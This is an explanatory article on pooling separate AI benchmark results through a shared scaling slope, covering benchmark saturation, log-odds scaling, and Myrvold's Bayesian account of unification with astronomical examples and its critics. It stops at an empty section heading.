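# Pooling separate AI benchmark results through a shared scaling parameter

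## Benchmarks, scaling laws and the problem of separate measurements

Pooling means fitting one statistical model to several sets of data together, so that all of them help determine its parameters. Forecasters of artificial intelligence pool results from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outside groups use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, and few AI models take all of them, so a forecaster who wants a long trend has to combine results from several. This requires an assumption about what the benchmarks have in common, such as that one underlying ability drives all the scores, or that extra computing power raises them all at the same pace. If the assumption is right, a result in mathematics is evidence about coding, but a forecast based on a wrong assumption may look just as precise.

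### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and its score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives the code and a description of the issue, edits the code, and succeeds if the result passes a set of automatic checks, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests. Epoch AI also developed FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

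A score of this kind is an average of passes and fails, so it has a sampling error. For n tasks and a success rate s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). At a score of 50%, it is 2.3 percentage points on the 484 SWE-bench tasks that Epoch AI uses and 7.8 points on the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private for testing.

The score also depends on things other than the model, so a series of scores can jump without any change in the underlying ability. Coding agents work through a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and act in steps. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text length for SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of the key models it re-ran improved significantly. Faulty tasks also affect scores. Epoch AI puts the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5–10%, and its June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in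 42% of the problems.

### Why forecasters have many short series

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, have risen from near chance to near the highest achievable score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when random guessing yields 25%. GPT-3 reached 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

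A benchmark score carries little information near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both get 0%, and a good model and an extremely good one both get 100%. In July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, and most leading models scored 0% (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Anyone fitting a trend at that point had only zeros and a handful of solved problems to work with. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That score was on the corrected version of the test, and the corrections probably account for part of the rise.

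The flat stretch at the top is called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. If the best models cluster well below that ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Its saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied showed high or very high saturation. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) used a cruder criterion, counting a reasoning benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%, and found that nearly all those released before 2025 met it.

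Models master the easy questions first, and a question that every model answers correctly no longer distinguishes between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of informative questions shrinks as a benchmark ages, until differences in score depend on the hard questions that remain.

AI models can outgrow benchmarks quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host estimates that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. The discussion counts GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, as a success because it lasted about two years. Testers often stop adding results once a benchmark is outgrown. Vals AI's results page *SWE-bench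 Verified* shows a top score of 97% on September 1, 2026, and a notice that the testing company no longer runs the test on new models.

A forecaster's table of benchmark results is mostly blank. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would hold 6,802 scores, so more than four in five cells were empty, even after they dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

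### Scaling laws, the logistic curve and log-odds

Forecasters extend such series with scaling laws, fitted formulas that give performance as a function of model size, training data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The classic ones describe loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trace them through work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, and give the common form:

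L = E + A/s^α + B/t^β

Here s is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), t is the number of training tokens (word fragments), and E is a floor that remains however large s and t become. The other letters are constants to fit. Each of the last two terms is a power law, so it shrinks by the same proportion every time its variable doubles. If α were 0.3, doubling the parameters would cut the middle term by about 19%, whether the model started small or large. For the usual kind of language model, compute is roughly 6 × s × t.

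People seldom want to forecast loss itself, and benchmark scores behave differently from loss because they must stay between 0% and 100%. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore uses the logistic curve, score = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The score is near 0% when x is very negative, reaches 50% at x = 0, and levels off near 100% when x is large.

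The log-odds transform undoes the bend. It replaces a score p by ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success, which on a logistic curve is simply x. Take an invented benchmark on which each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds:

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 10 | −1 | 27% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 73% |
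| 10,000 | 2 | 88% |

In log-odds, the scores rise in a straight line, and the steepness of that line is the benchmark's scaling slope. Forecasters like a straight line because it takes only two numbers to describe. In percentage points, the same scores rise by 15, 23, 23 and 15, which might look like a speed-up followed by a slowdown.

For multiple-choice tests, the curve needs a floor at the score expected from guessing. Cai and colleagues write the expected score as γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^(−x)), with γ = 0.25 for four answer options. By this measure, GPT-2's 32.4% on MMLU was only about a tenth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

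The transform exaggerates small differences in score near 0% and 100%. On a test of 41 problems, going from 20 solved to 21 raises the log-odds by 0.10, but going from one to two raises them by 0.72. A score of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds. New, hard benchmarks, the ones forecasters most want to predict, therefore start with the least informative data.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining limited data with earlier beliefs. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

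Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark, and we want to know whether the slope, the amount that tenfold compute adds to the log-odds, is 1 or 2. A slope of 1 predicts a score of 73% for the larger model, and a slope of 2 predicts 88%. The larger model then solves nine of ten tasks, which has a probability of 0.16 if the slope is 1 and 0.38 if it is 2. This result raises the probability of the steeper slope from 50% to 70% for someone who began at even odds, but only from 20% to 37% for someone who initially favored the shallower slope. Had the model solved 90 of 100 tasks, the data would have outweighed either prior, and both people would be nearly certain of the steeper slope.

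For forecasters with short series, as with the ten tasks, the prior usually still matters a good deal. Pooling lets them base part of that prior on other benchmarks.

### Why separate results stay separate

Imagine coding scores for five models, ending in December 2025, and mathematics scores for five different models. Call the coding slope a and the mathematics slope b, and fit each to its own data. The joint likelihood then splits into two factors:

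P(coding scores, mathematics scores | a, b) = P(coding scores | a) × P(mathematics scores | b)

If the prior also treats a and b as independent, the posterior splits in the same way, and the mathematics scores have no effect on the estimate of a or the coding forecast, however many are added. Progress in the two fields may be closely linked, but this model cannot represent the link. A further hypothesis is needed to make either set of results informative about the other, and a hypothesis that does so unifies them in the sense that the philosopher Wayne Myrvold has made precise.

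If two benchmarks have some AI models in common, one can check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. With no overlap, even the comparison of levels is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues place models and benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty, and note that adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. To prevent this, they fix one benchmark at zero. But if two groups of benchmarks have no model in common, either group can be shifted along the scale with its models without changing any predictions, and fixing one benchmark sets the position of only its own group.

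Software will still print an estimate for a comparison between disconnected groups, with an error bar like any other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which fits a joint statistical model to nine agent benchmarks, warns that priors can produce estimates for weakly supported comparisons but cannot supply the missing evidence between disconnected groups.

### Three things that benchmarks can share

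One way to link benchmarks is through a shared capability score. Ho and colleagues give each AI model a single number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and set the log-odds of the model's score on the benchmark equal to α(C − D). A strong coding result therefore raises a model's estimated capability and its predicted score in mathematics. This approach requires models tested on several benchmarks, but no information about compute or dates. Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on this approach, putting 41 benchmarks on one scale.

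A shared scaling slope links two benchmarks even when no model has been tested on both. If the log-odds in coding rise by 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, the forecaster also uses 1.2 for mathematics. This is a strong assumption about raw benchmarks, and Cai and colleagues apply it to underlying skills instead. They assume that each skill improves with model size and training data at a rate common to all model families (groups of models built with the same recipe), while each benchmark has its own mix of skills. Scores on two benchmarks with different mixes can then rise at different speeds and still help estimate the same rates.

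The most cautious option is to give each benchmark its own slope but treat all the slopes as draws from a shared bell curve. If three benchmarks have slopes of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, a fourth probably has a slope near 1.1, though its own scores can shift that estimate. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure for the effect of model size. It estimates the average slope and how much slopes vary across benchmarks, model architectures, contributors and kinds of post-training.

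With any of these, it is useful to ask whether the sharing changes the forecast. The pooled and separate forecasts may hardly differ for a benchmark with a long, clean series of its own, but the pooled forecast for a benchmark with three scores near zero may depend almost entirely on the other benchmarks.

Whether the data support a shared slope is a separate question. Hardy and colleagues had results for more than 4,000 models and found that, on raw scores, the spread of slopes was nearly as large as the average slope. They concluded that an average scaling law would mislead. They could see the spread because they had let the slopes vary. If they had assumed a common slope, they would have obtained a single estimate with a narrow error bar, because they had so many models.

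## How a shared parameter makes separate findings inform one another

A forecaster who assumes that coding and mathematics benchmarks share a slope is assuming that coding results are evidence about mathematics. Whether the results can also support that assumption is less obvious. Myrvold addressed this question for scientific theories in general in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003). He argued that a theory that makes two findings informative about each other can gain evidence that neither finding provides alone. His argument uses only the ordinary rules of probability and does not assume that nature is simple. It does not cover everything that people call unification, and Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid object in *Unification and Surprise* (2025) that it takes too narrow a view of evidence.

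### Measuring relevance in bits

Informational relevance is the amount by which learning one proposition changes the probability of another, on a logarithmic scale:

I(q, p | b) = log₂ [Pr(q | p, b) / Pr(q | b)]

Here b is the background knowledge, Pr(q | b) is the probability of q given b, and Pr(q | p, b) is the probability of q given both p and b. Suppose a forecaster gives a steep mathematics slope a probability of 25%, and raises this to 50% on learning that the coding slope is steep. The probability has doubled, so the relevance is one bit. The relevance would be two bits if the probability had quadrupled, zero if it had stayed the same, and minus one bit if it had halved.

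The measure is symmetric because the ratio inside the logarithm equals Pr(p, q | b) / [Pr(p | b) × Pr(q | b)], which does not change when p and q are swapped. The mathematics and coding findings are therefore equally informative about each other. The measure also depends on the forecaster's probabilities, so two forecasters with different background beliefs can disagree about how relevant one benchmark is to another without either making a mistake.

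Myrvold derives the formula from four conditions. The measure must change smoothly with the probabilities, and it must be zero when p and q are independent. If two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, and remain so given q, their contributions must add. Evidence that makes q certain must provide −log₂ Pr(q | b) bits, so learning which of eight equally likely values is true provides three bits. The first three conditions allow only a logarithm of the ratio, and the fourth sets its scale. It must be a logarithm because independent pieces of evidence multiply the probability of q, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

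Information theorists usually average this quantity over all possible outcomes and call the result mutual information. Relevance between two particular findings is negative when one makes the other less likely, although the average is never negative.

The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies two findings is the relevance they have to each other if h is true, minus the relevance they have anyway:

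U(p₁, p₂; h | b) = I(p₁, p₂ | h, b) − I(p₁, p₂ | b)

This is mutual information unification. The last term applies to someone who does not yet know whether h is true, and who may already expect some agreement between the findings just because h might be true.

### How relevance turns into support

The same measure can express how strongly evidence e supports a hypothesis: I(h, e) is the logarithm of the factor by which e raises the probability of h. (The background b applies throughout, and the formulas from here on omit it.) For two findings together, Bayes' theorem gives that factor as

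Pr(h | e₁, e₂) / Pr(h) = Pr(e₁, e₂ | h) / Pr(e₁, e₂)

By the definition of relevance, the probability of two findings together is the product of their separate probabilities, times 2 to the power of their relevance. This applies to the top and the bottom of the fraction:

Pr(e₁, e₂ | h) = Pr(e₁ | h) × Pr(e₂ | h) × 2^I(e₁, e₂ | h)

Pr(e₁, e₂) = Pr(e₁) × Pr(e₂) × 2^I(e₁, e₂)

Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms leaves

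I(h, e₁ & e₂) = I(h, e₁) + I(h, e₂) + U(e₁, e₂; h)

The joint support for h is therefore the support from each finding alone plus the degree to which h unifies them. Two hypotheses can get equal support from each finding alone and still differ in their support from the pair. The extra support for the more unifying hypothesis follows from Bayes' theorem, so it needs no special rule. Myrvold illustrates this in a footnote, where an imagined preacher of unification tells a Bayesian to raise his credence in unifying hypotheses, but only by exactly as much as he would anyway.

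A second version compares h directly with its negation. The statistician I. J. Good defined the weight of evidence as W(h, e) = log₂ [Pr(e | h) / Pr(e | not-h)], which is the amount that e adds to the logarithm of the odds on h. The same steps give

W(h, e₁ & e₂) = W(h, e₁) + W(h, e₂) + U(e₁, e₂; h) − U(e₁, e₂; not-h)

Both U terms contain the relevance that the findings already have to each other, so it cancels, leaving their relevance to each other if h is true minus their relevance to each other if h is false. This form is often more useful for benchmarks because it draws attention to the alternatives to h. If coding and mathematics scores would probably rise at similar rates even without a common slope, finding similar rates gives little support to the hypothesis that they share one.

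### Eight possible slopes

For example, suppose a benchmark's slope can take one of eight equally likely values: 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.3. One study gives the exact slope in coding, and another gives the exact slope in mathematics. Under the "shared" hypothesis, both fields have the same slope. Under the "separate" hypothesis, each field has its own slope, and knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2.

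| Finding | Probability if shared | Probability if separate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding slope is 1.1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Mathematics slope is 1.1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Both slopes are 1.1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Coding slope is 1.1, mathematics slope is 0.8 | 0 | 1/64 |

Neither study by itself favors one hypothesis over the other, because a coding slope of 1.1 is equally likely under both hypotheses, and so is a mathematics slope of 1.1. All the support therefore has to come from the U term.

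If the slope is shared, learning the coding result raises the probability of a mathematics slope of 1.1 from 1/8 to 1, a relevance of 3 bits. For someone who is still undecided, the probability that both slopes are 1.1 is the average of 1/8 and 1/64, or 9/128. This is 4.5 times what it would be if the findings were independent, so their relevance is log₂ 4.5, or 2.17 bits. The difference, 3 − 2.17, gives U = 0.83 bits. In ordinary numbers that is a factor of 16/9, which lifts "shared" from 1/2 to 8/9. Had the mathematics slope been 0.8, the probability of "shared" would have dropped to zero. (With real estimates, which have error bars, a disagreement of this kind would only lower it.)

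The weight of evidence is a full 3 bits because the findings have no relevance to each other under "separate". The agreement raises the odds on "shared" from 1:1 to 8:1. It would multiply anyone's odds by eight, but U depends on the prior. A skeptic who began with a 1% probability for "shared" would get a U of 2.90 bits from the agreement and end at 7.5%. Someone who began at 90% would get only 0.13 bits and end at 98.6%, because they already expected agreement.

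Each additional finding that agrees strengthens the case for a shared slope. If a third field also turned out to have a slope of 1.1, the three findings together would favor "shared" by 64 to 1. Vaguer findings provide weaker evidence. If each study could only place its slope in the upper or lower half of the range, two "upper" results would favor "shared" by just 2 to 1. Many short benchmark series are similarly imprecise, and their slopes are compatible with one another mainly because each is compatible with almost any value.

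If two exact findings matched among 64 possible slopes, they would favor a shared slope over independent ones by 64 to 1. Myrvold disagrees here with the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who in 1994 attributed the merit of unified theories to their resistance to overfitting, the tendency of a flexible curve to follow errors in the data. That advantage shrinks as measurements improve, but the support from unification does not. A forecaster who pools benchmarks may want steadier estimates or evidence that the slopes are equal. Sharing a slope steadies the estimates from noisy series, and it can do so even when the slopes are only roughly equal. Evidence that they are equal requires series precise enough to have shown a difference.

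### Newton's exponent

Isaac Newton's argument for the inverse-square law of gravity is the closest historical model for a shared scaling slope, because the unknown quantity is again an exponent. Take the hypothesis that a single force, directed at the Sun, acts on all the planets and varies as some power of distance:

f(r) = k × r^λ

Newton relied on two facts that have no obvious connection. The first describes each planet's orbit, a slightly flattened circle that keeps almost the same orientation, so the aphelion, the point farthest from the Sun, hardly moves from one revolution to the next. The second, Kepler's period law, relates the orbits of different planets. The time a planet takes to go around grows as the 3/2 power of its mean distance from the Sun, so a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long.

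Each fact is a measurement of λ. For a nearly circular orbit under a power-law force, the aphelion advances in every revolution by

p = 360° × (1/√(3 + λ) − 1)

If p is zero, λ must be −2. Newton calculated in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* that if the aphelion advanced by 3° in each revolution, the force would have to fall off as the 2 4/243 power of distance (about 2.016) instead of the square. The test is sensitive because the advance builds up over many revolutions.

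A planet moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the center in proportion to r/T². If the period law says that T grows as r^s, the acceleration varies as r^(1 − 2s), so λ = 1 − 2s. Kepler's s = 3/2 again gives λ = −2.

| Exponent λ | Advance of the aphelion per revolution | Period grows as |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −105.4° | r^1 |
| −1.9 | −16.8° | r^1.45 |
| −2 | 0° | r^1.5 |
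| −2.1 | +19.5° | r^1.55 |

If a single power-law force is at work, only the combinations in rows like these are possible. An astronomer who knew that the orbits keep their orientation could have derived Kepler's law without having heard of it, and one who knew Kepler's law could have derived the fixed orientation. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases in which different classes of fact lead to the same result. Myrvold takes this to mean, in mathematical theories, that a coefficient calculated from one class of facts agrees with its value from another.

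Without the power law, the connection disappears. A planet's precession (the turning of its orbit) depends on how the force changes over the narrow band of distances the planet covers, while Kepler's law depends on how strong the force is at the distances of the different planets. If the force could vary with distance in any way, with every way equally likely, we could not infer its strength near Jupiter from its behavior near Mars, and the two facts would be independent. Any family of curves would restore the connection if the force's behavior at some distances constrained its behavior at others. The straight line in log-odds does the same for benchmarks by linking the scores of small models to those of large ones, and a common slope extends that link across benchmarks.

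Myrvold also considers a rival theory on which every planet has its own power-law force. The separate exponents might all be equal, and a supporter of the theory might even think this likely. But anyone who regards the forces as distinct has to allow some real chance that the exponents differ, or it is hard to see what "distinct" means. Agreement is stronger evidence for a shared exponent when that chance is larger. In the example with eight slopes, if people who believe in separate slopes still give a 50% probability to their being equal, agreement favors "shared" by only 2 to 1, instead of 8 to 1. Two benchmarks that both consist of repairing Python code might well have similar slopes under any theory, so a match between them would be weaker evidence for a general rate of progress than a match between coding and mathematics.

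Discover's *The Inverse-What Law?* describes a Bayesian analysis that pooled the positions and velocities of the eight planets at a single moment in 2009 to estimate one exponent for how gravity declines with distance. It put the exponent between 1.989 and 2.052, with 95% confidence. One planet's position and velocity at one instant could not have fixed both the strength of the force and its exponent, so the narrow range depends heavily on the assumption that all eight planets obey the same law, which the range does not test.

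### Copernicus, Ptolemy and a link added by hand

The historian Thomas Kuhn thought the first astronomers to choose between Ptolemy's Earth-centered system and Copernicus's Sun-centered system had only taste to go on. Both systems used more than thirty circles, and they predicted the positions of the planets about equally well. Myrvold thinks this conclusion is premature, because Kuhn overlooked a connection in the data that one system explains and the other leaves as a coincidence.

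Mars takes 1.88 years to circle the sky relative to the stars, and every 2.14 years it appears to move backwards for a while. In the Copernican system, these reversals happen because the Earth, on its faster inner orbit, catches up with Mars and passes it. The Earth completes one revolution a year and Mars completes 1/1.88, or 0.532, so the Earth gains 0.468 of a revolution each year and passes Mars every 1/0.468 = 2.14 years. The interval between reversals can therefore be calculated from the time Mars takes to go around.

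In the Ptolemaic system, Mars moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose center moves around the Earth on a larger circle. Mars appears to reverse when its motion on the small circle runs against that of the large one. An astronomer could set the speed on the epicycle separately to produce reversals at almost any interval, so the figure of 1.88 years does not help predict the figure of 2.14 years. Each figure alone is about equally probable under either system, but the pair is much more probable under the Copernican one.

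This comparison is unfair to Ptolemy, whose actual system included the connection. It required the line from the center of the epicycle to Mars to stay parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. With this rule, the period of Mars fixes the interval between reversals, just as it does for Copernicus. The Ptolemaic system with this rule therefore unifies the two figures equally well, and the data multiply its probability by about the same factor.

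The two systems have different prior probabilities. The strengthened system is a special case of the general idea that planets move on epicycles around the Earth, and before seeing the data there was no reason to expect that particular alignment. If the Copernican idea and the general Ptolemaic idea start out equally probable, and one in a hundred of the ways to set up the epicycles has the alignment, then the strengthened system starts out a hundredth as probable as the Copernican one. The data raise both probabilities by the same factor, so it is still a hundredth as probable afterwards.

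The eight slopes give the same result exactly. Consider the hypothesis that the slopes in coding and mathematics are separate but happen to be equal. Its prior is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. When both studies report 1.1, it rises to 1/9, a factor of 16/9, which is precisely the factor by which "shared" rose from 1/2 to 8/9. (Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, has a version with two matching records of ten coin tosses, where the coincidence hypothesis starts 1,024 times lower than plain independence.)

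A modeler can require equal slopes for any set of benchmarks, and the requirement will tie the results together as tightly as a real common cause would. The two cases differ in how probable equal slopes were before anyone looked at them. A forecaster has grounds for a substantial prior on equal slopes if they can explain why additional compute should improve coding and mathematics at the same pace, but not if they adopted the rule because it made the model easier to fit. In the latter case, they should expect a correspondingly lower posterior.

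A low prior can also outweigh good unification. Ptolemy believed that if the Earth turned, clouds and thrown objects would be left behind. Somebody convinced of this could accept that the Copernican system explained the reversals and still reject it. A successful link also doesn't always identify its source. In the astronomer Tycho Brahe's system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. The relative motions are the same as in the Copernican system, so the two figures for Mars fit together equally well. They were evidence that the planets circle the Sun, but they could not settle whether the Earth does. Similarly, matching slopes on two benchmarks might be good evidence of a common influence without showing much about what that influence is.

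### Why the relevance disappears once every parameter is fixed

Ptolemy and Copernicus published complete systems that specified every radius and period. Myrvold points out that such a system has no unifying power in the sense defined above. If it entails both findings, each has a probability of 1 given the system, so learning one cannot raise the probability of the other, and their relevance to each other is log₂ 1 = 0.

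One finding is relevant to another only if something that bears on both is still unknown. In the example, the hypothesis that both fields share a slope of exactly 1.1 predicts the mathematics result with certainty, so the coding result can't change that prediction. The looser hypothesis "shared" leaves the value of the slope unknown. The coding result then identifies that value, which predicts the slope in mathematics.

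The same holds for noisy measurements. If the common slope is a, the joint likelihood is

P(coding scores, mathematics scores | a) = P(coding scores | a) × P(mathematics scores | a)

For any fixed a, the coding and mathematics scores are independent, since the only remaining variation in each set is its own sampling error. The likelihood is therefore a product of one factor for coding and one for mathematics, as it would be with two separate slopes, except that the same a appears in both factors. When we average over the possible values of a, the result no longer splits into a factor for each subject, so each set of scores provides information about the other.

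A hypothesis that merely lists the findings gets no credit for linking them either. Given that both slopes are 1.1, each finding is already certain, so learning one does not change the probability of the other.

"Shared" keeps its eightfold advantage when the relevance disappears, but the advantage now comes entirely from the priors. The complete hypothesis "shared, at 1.1" has a prior of 1/16, because "shared" divides its probability of 1/2 among eight values. The complete hypothesis "separate, and both at 1.1" has a prior of 1/128, because "separate" divides its 1/2 among 64 combinations. Both predict the findings perfectly, so updating on the data multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, about 14. The posteriors are 8/9 and 1/9, the same as before.

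When each model uses its best-fitting values, a model with separate slopes always fits at least as well as one with a common slope, because it can set its slopes equal. Comparing models by fit alone is therefore misleading, since it never favors a common slope. The advantage of sharing a slope appears only when the comparison also accounts for the other results that separate slopes would have allowed.

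If the background knowledge b already contains the two findings, both have a probability of 1 and they can't raise the probability of any hypothesis. Myrvold therefore asks what probabilities would have been reasonable for someone who knew roughly how planets move but had not seen the figures. Benchmark forecasters usually choose their models after seeing the scores, so they have to ask the same hypothetical question. If a modeler gives a common slope a high prior because two slopes look similar, and then counts that similarity as evidence for a common slope, they are using it twice.

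### Relevance given a hypothesis, and support for it

If the slope is shared, coding results are informative about mathematics. This is easy to confuse with the separate claim that the results are evidence that the slope is shared.

The claim about relevance is true by construction, whatever the scores, because it only describes what the hypothesis implies. It would also hold for a model that tied the coding slope to something unrelated, such as the price of copper. The claim about support holds only if the measurements agree where they could have disagreed.

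The claims differ most when only one field has data. Suppose the coding study reports a slope of 1.1 and nobody has yet measured the slope in mathematics. A forecaster who assumes a common slope will be certain that the mathematics slope is also 1.1. But the coding result doesn't change the probability that the slope is shared, which is still 1/2. A forecaster who accounts for this uncertainty gives a mathematics slope of 1.1 a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, or 56%. The other 44 percentage points of the first forecaster's confidence come from assuming a common slope.

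A forecaster also cannot expect in advance that the mathematics study will, on average, raise the probability that the slope is shared. Before the results are in, the probability that the slopes will match is 9/16. A match would raise the probability of a shared slope to 8/9, and a mismatch would reduce it to zero. The weighted average is 9/16 × 8/9 = 1/2, which is the starting probability. A result can raise the probability only if some other possible result would have lowered it. A fitting procedure that would have produced a single slope from any data therefore provides no evidence that the slope is shared.

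Astronomers once ran a test that could have either supported or ruled out a shared exponent. By the late nineteenth century they knew that the perihelion of Mercury, its closest point to the Sun, advances by about 43 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory can account for. In 1894 the astronomer Hall proposed in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* that gravity might not follow an exact inverse-square law. An exponent of 2.00000016 would produce the observed motion.

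The perfect fit to Mercury was not evidence for the new law, since one could choose an exponent to match any small advance. If the same exponent applied to every planet, however, Mercury's advance was highly informative about the others. For a nearly circular orbit with this exponent, Newton's formula gives an advance of about 0.1 arcseconds per revolution. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century, which yields the 43 arcseconds. The Earth makes 100, so its perihelion should show an unexplained advance of about 10 arcseconds a century. Hall wrote that the idea still had to be compared with observations.

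The exponent that fitted Mercury spoiled the results for the other planets, according to Berche and Medina (2024) in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* reports that changing the inverse-square law also conflicts with precise observations of the Moon. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually accounted for the 43 arcseconds in a different way. If astronomers had been able to track only Mercury, they would have had an exponent precise to eight decimal places and no observations to contradict it.

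## Disputes over whether unification counts as evidence

In Myrvold's algebra, the support that two findings give a hypothesis equals the sum of their separate contributions plus U, which measures how much more relevant the findings are to each other if the hypothesis is true. His critics accept the algebra but ask whether U should be called unification, and whether it explains why scientists give credit to unified theories. Their answers affect anyone who treats matching measurements as evidence of a common source.

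### Lange's counterexamples

The philosopher Marc Lange replied to Myrvold in 2004 with cases in which relevance and unification do not go together. In one, a patient has pleuritis, an inflammation of the lining around the lungs, and a malar rash, a reddening across the cheeks. Lupus causes both. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard 2018) compares this diagnosis with a rival one in which flu causes the pleuritis and an unrelated disease, Bloom's syndrome, causes the rash. Lupus looks like the more unified explanation. But once we know that the patient has lupus, learning of the rash no longer changes the probability of pleuritis. The same holds if we know that the patient has the two separate diseases, so the symptoms have zero relevance to each other under either diagnosis.

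U can even be negative for lupus. Suppose 1% of patients have it, and each of two symptoms appears in half of those patients and in 1% of everyone else, independently of the other symptom within each group. Before a diagnosis, either symptom makes lupus more likely, and therefore the other symptom too. Their relevance to each other is then 3.55 bits, but it is zero given lupus, so U is −3.55 bits. Yet the two symptoms together raise the probability of lupus from 1% to 96%, because each provides 5.07 bits of support on its own.

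Lange's other main case is Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light is quantized, which connected several apparently unrelated phenomena, such as the production of cathode rays by X-rays. Lange compares it with the hypothesis that light is not quantized but, by coincidence, behaves as if it were. The phenomena are informative about each other to the same degree under both hypotheses, but Lange holds that they support Einstein's more. Castellani and colleagues summarize the complaint as being that Myrvold's criterion makes confirmation too easy in some cases and too difficult in others.

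### Myrvold's answer

In his second paper, Myrvold accepts that the two ideas are distinct and names them. U measures mutual information unification. Common origin unification means tracing several phenomena to one source, which may be a cause or another explanation, such as a law. Either can occur without the other.

He then argues that only the first adds to incremental support, the amount by which evidence raises a hypothesis's probability. By Bayes' theorem, if two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence raises the probability of both by the same factor, so neither gains extra support by describing a common cause.

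In his example of two matching records of ten coin tosses, the match equally supports "copied" (someone tossed one coin and entered the results twice) and "coincidence" (two coins happened to give the same results). For "coincidence", this support only offsets its low prior. If Lange means that a coincidence hypothesis deserves less belief in the end, Myrvold can agree and attribute the difference to the priors.

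The same goes for the two diagnoses. Suppose flu and Bloom's syndrome together produce the symptoms as reliably as lupus does. If each of the three diseases affects one patient in 100, and flu and Bloom's syndrome occur independently, only one patient in 10,000 has both. Lupus is then 100 times as probable as the pair, both before and after the doctor sees the symptoms. If lupus affected only one patient in 100,000, the pair would be ten times as probable as lupus, and it would be a mistake to prefer lupus just because it is a single cause.

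Blanchard argues that common origins affect these priors. The prior of a compound explanation depends on the priors of its parts and on how relevant the parts are to each other. Lupus explains both symptoms by the same fact, so its low prior counts only once, while the low priors of two unrelated diseases are multiplied. This does not support Lange's claim about light, because a brute coincidence can also be a single fact that accounts for several phenomena. Blanchard concludes that Bayesians should reject Lange's claim and considers this an acceptable consequence, so Castellani and colleagues are mistaken in presenting Blanchard as strengthening Lange's case on this point.

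Myrvold doubts that any general preference for common origins is justified, even in setting priors, because many patterns have no common origin. He instead offers the rule "Place little prior credence in things you take to be improbable," which he admits is empty.

Anyone who still wants to give a hypothesis extra credence for its explanatory quality has to say why people should reason differently from an ideal Bayesian. The philosopher Peter Lipton suggested that people judge likelihoods badly and can use the quality of an explanation as a substitute. Myrvold accepts this as a shortcut, but one that should be corrected whenever it conflicts with the probabilities. Lange argues in a later paper that explanatory reasoning is compatible with Bayesian confirmation, and that a hypothesis's explanatory quality can be a distinct reason to believe it within that framework.

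### How common causes fit in

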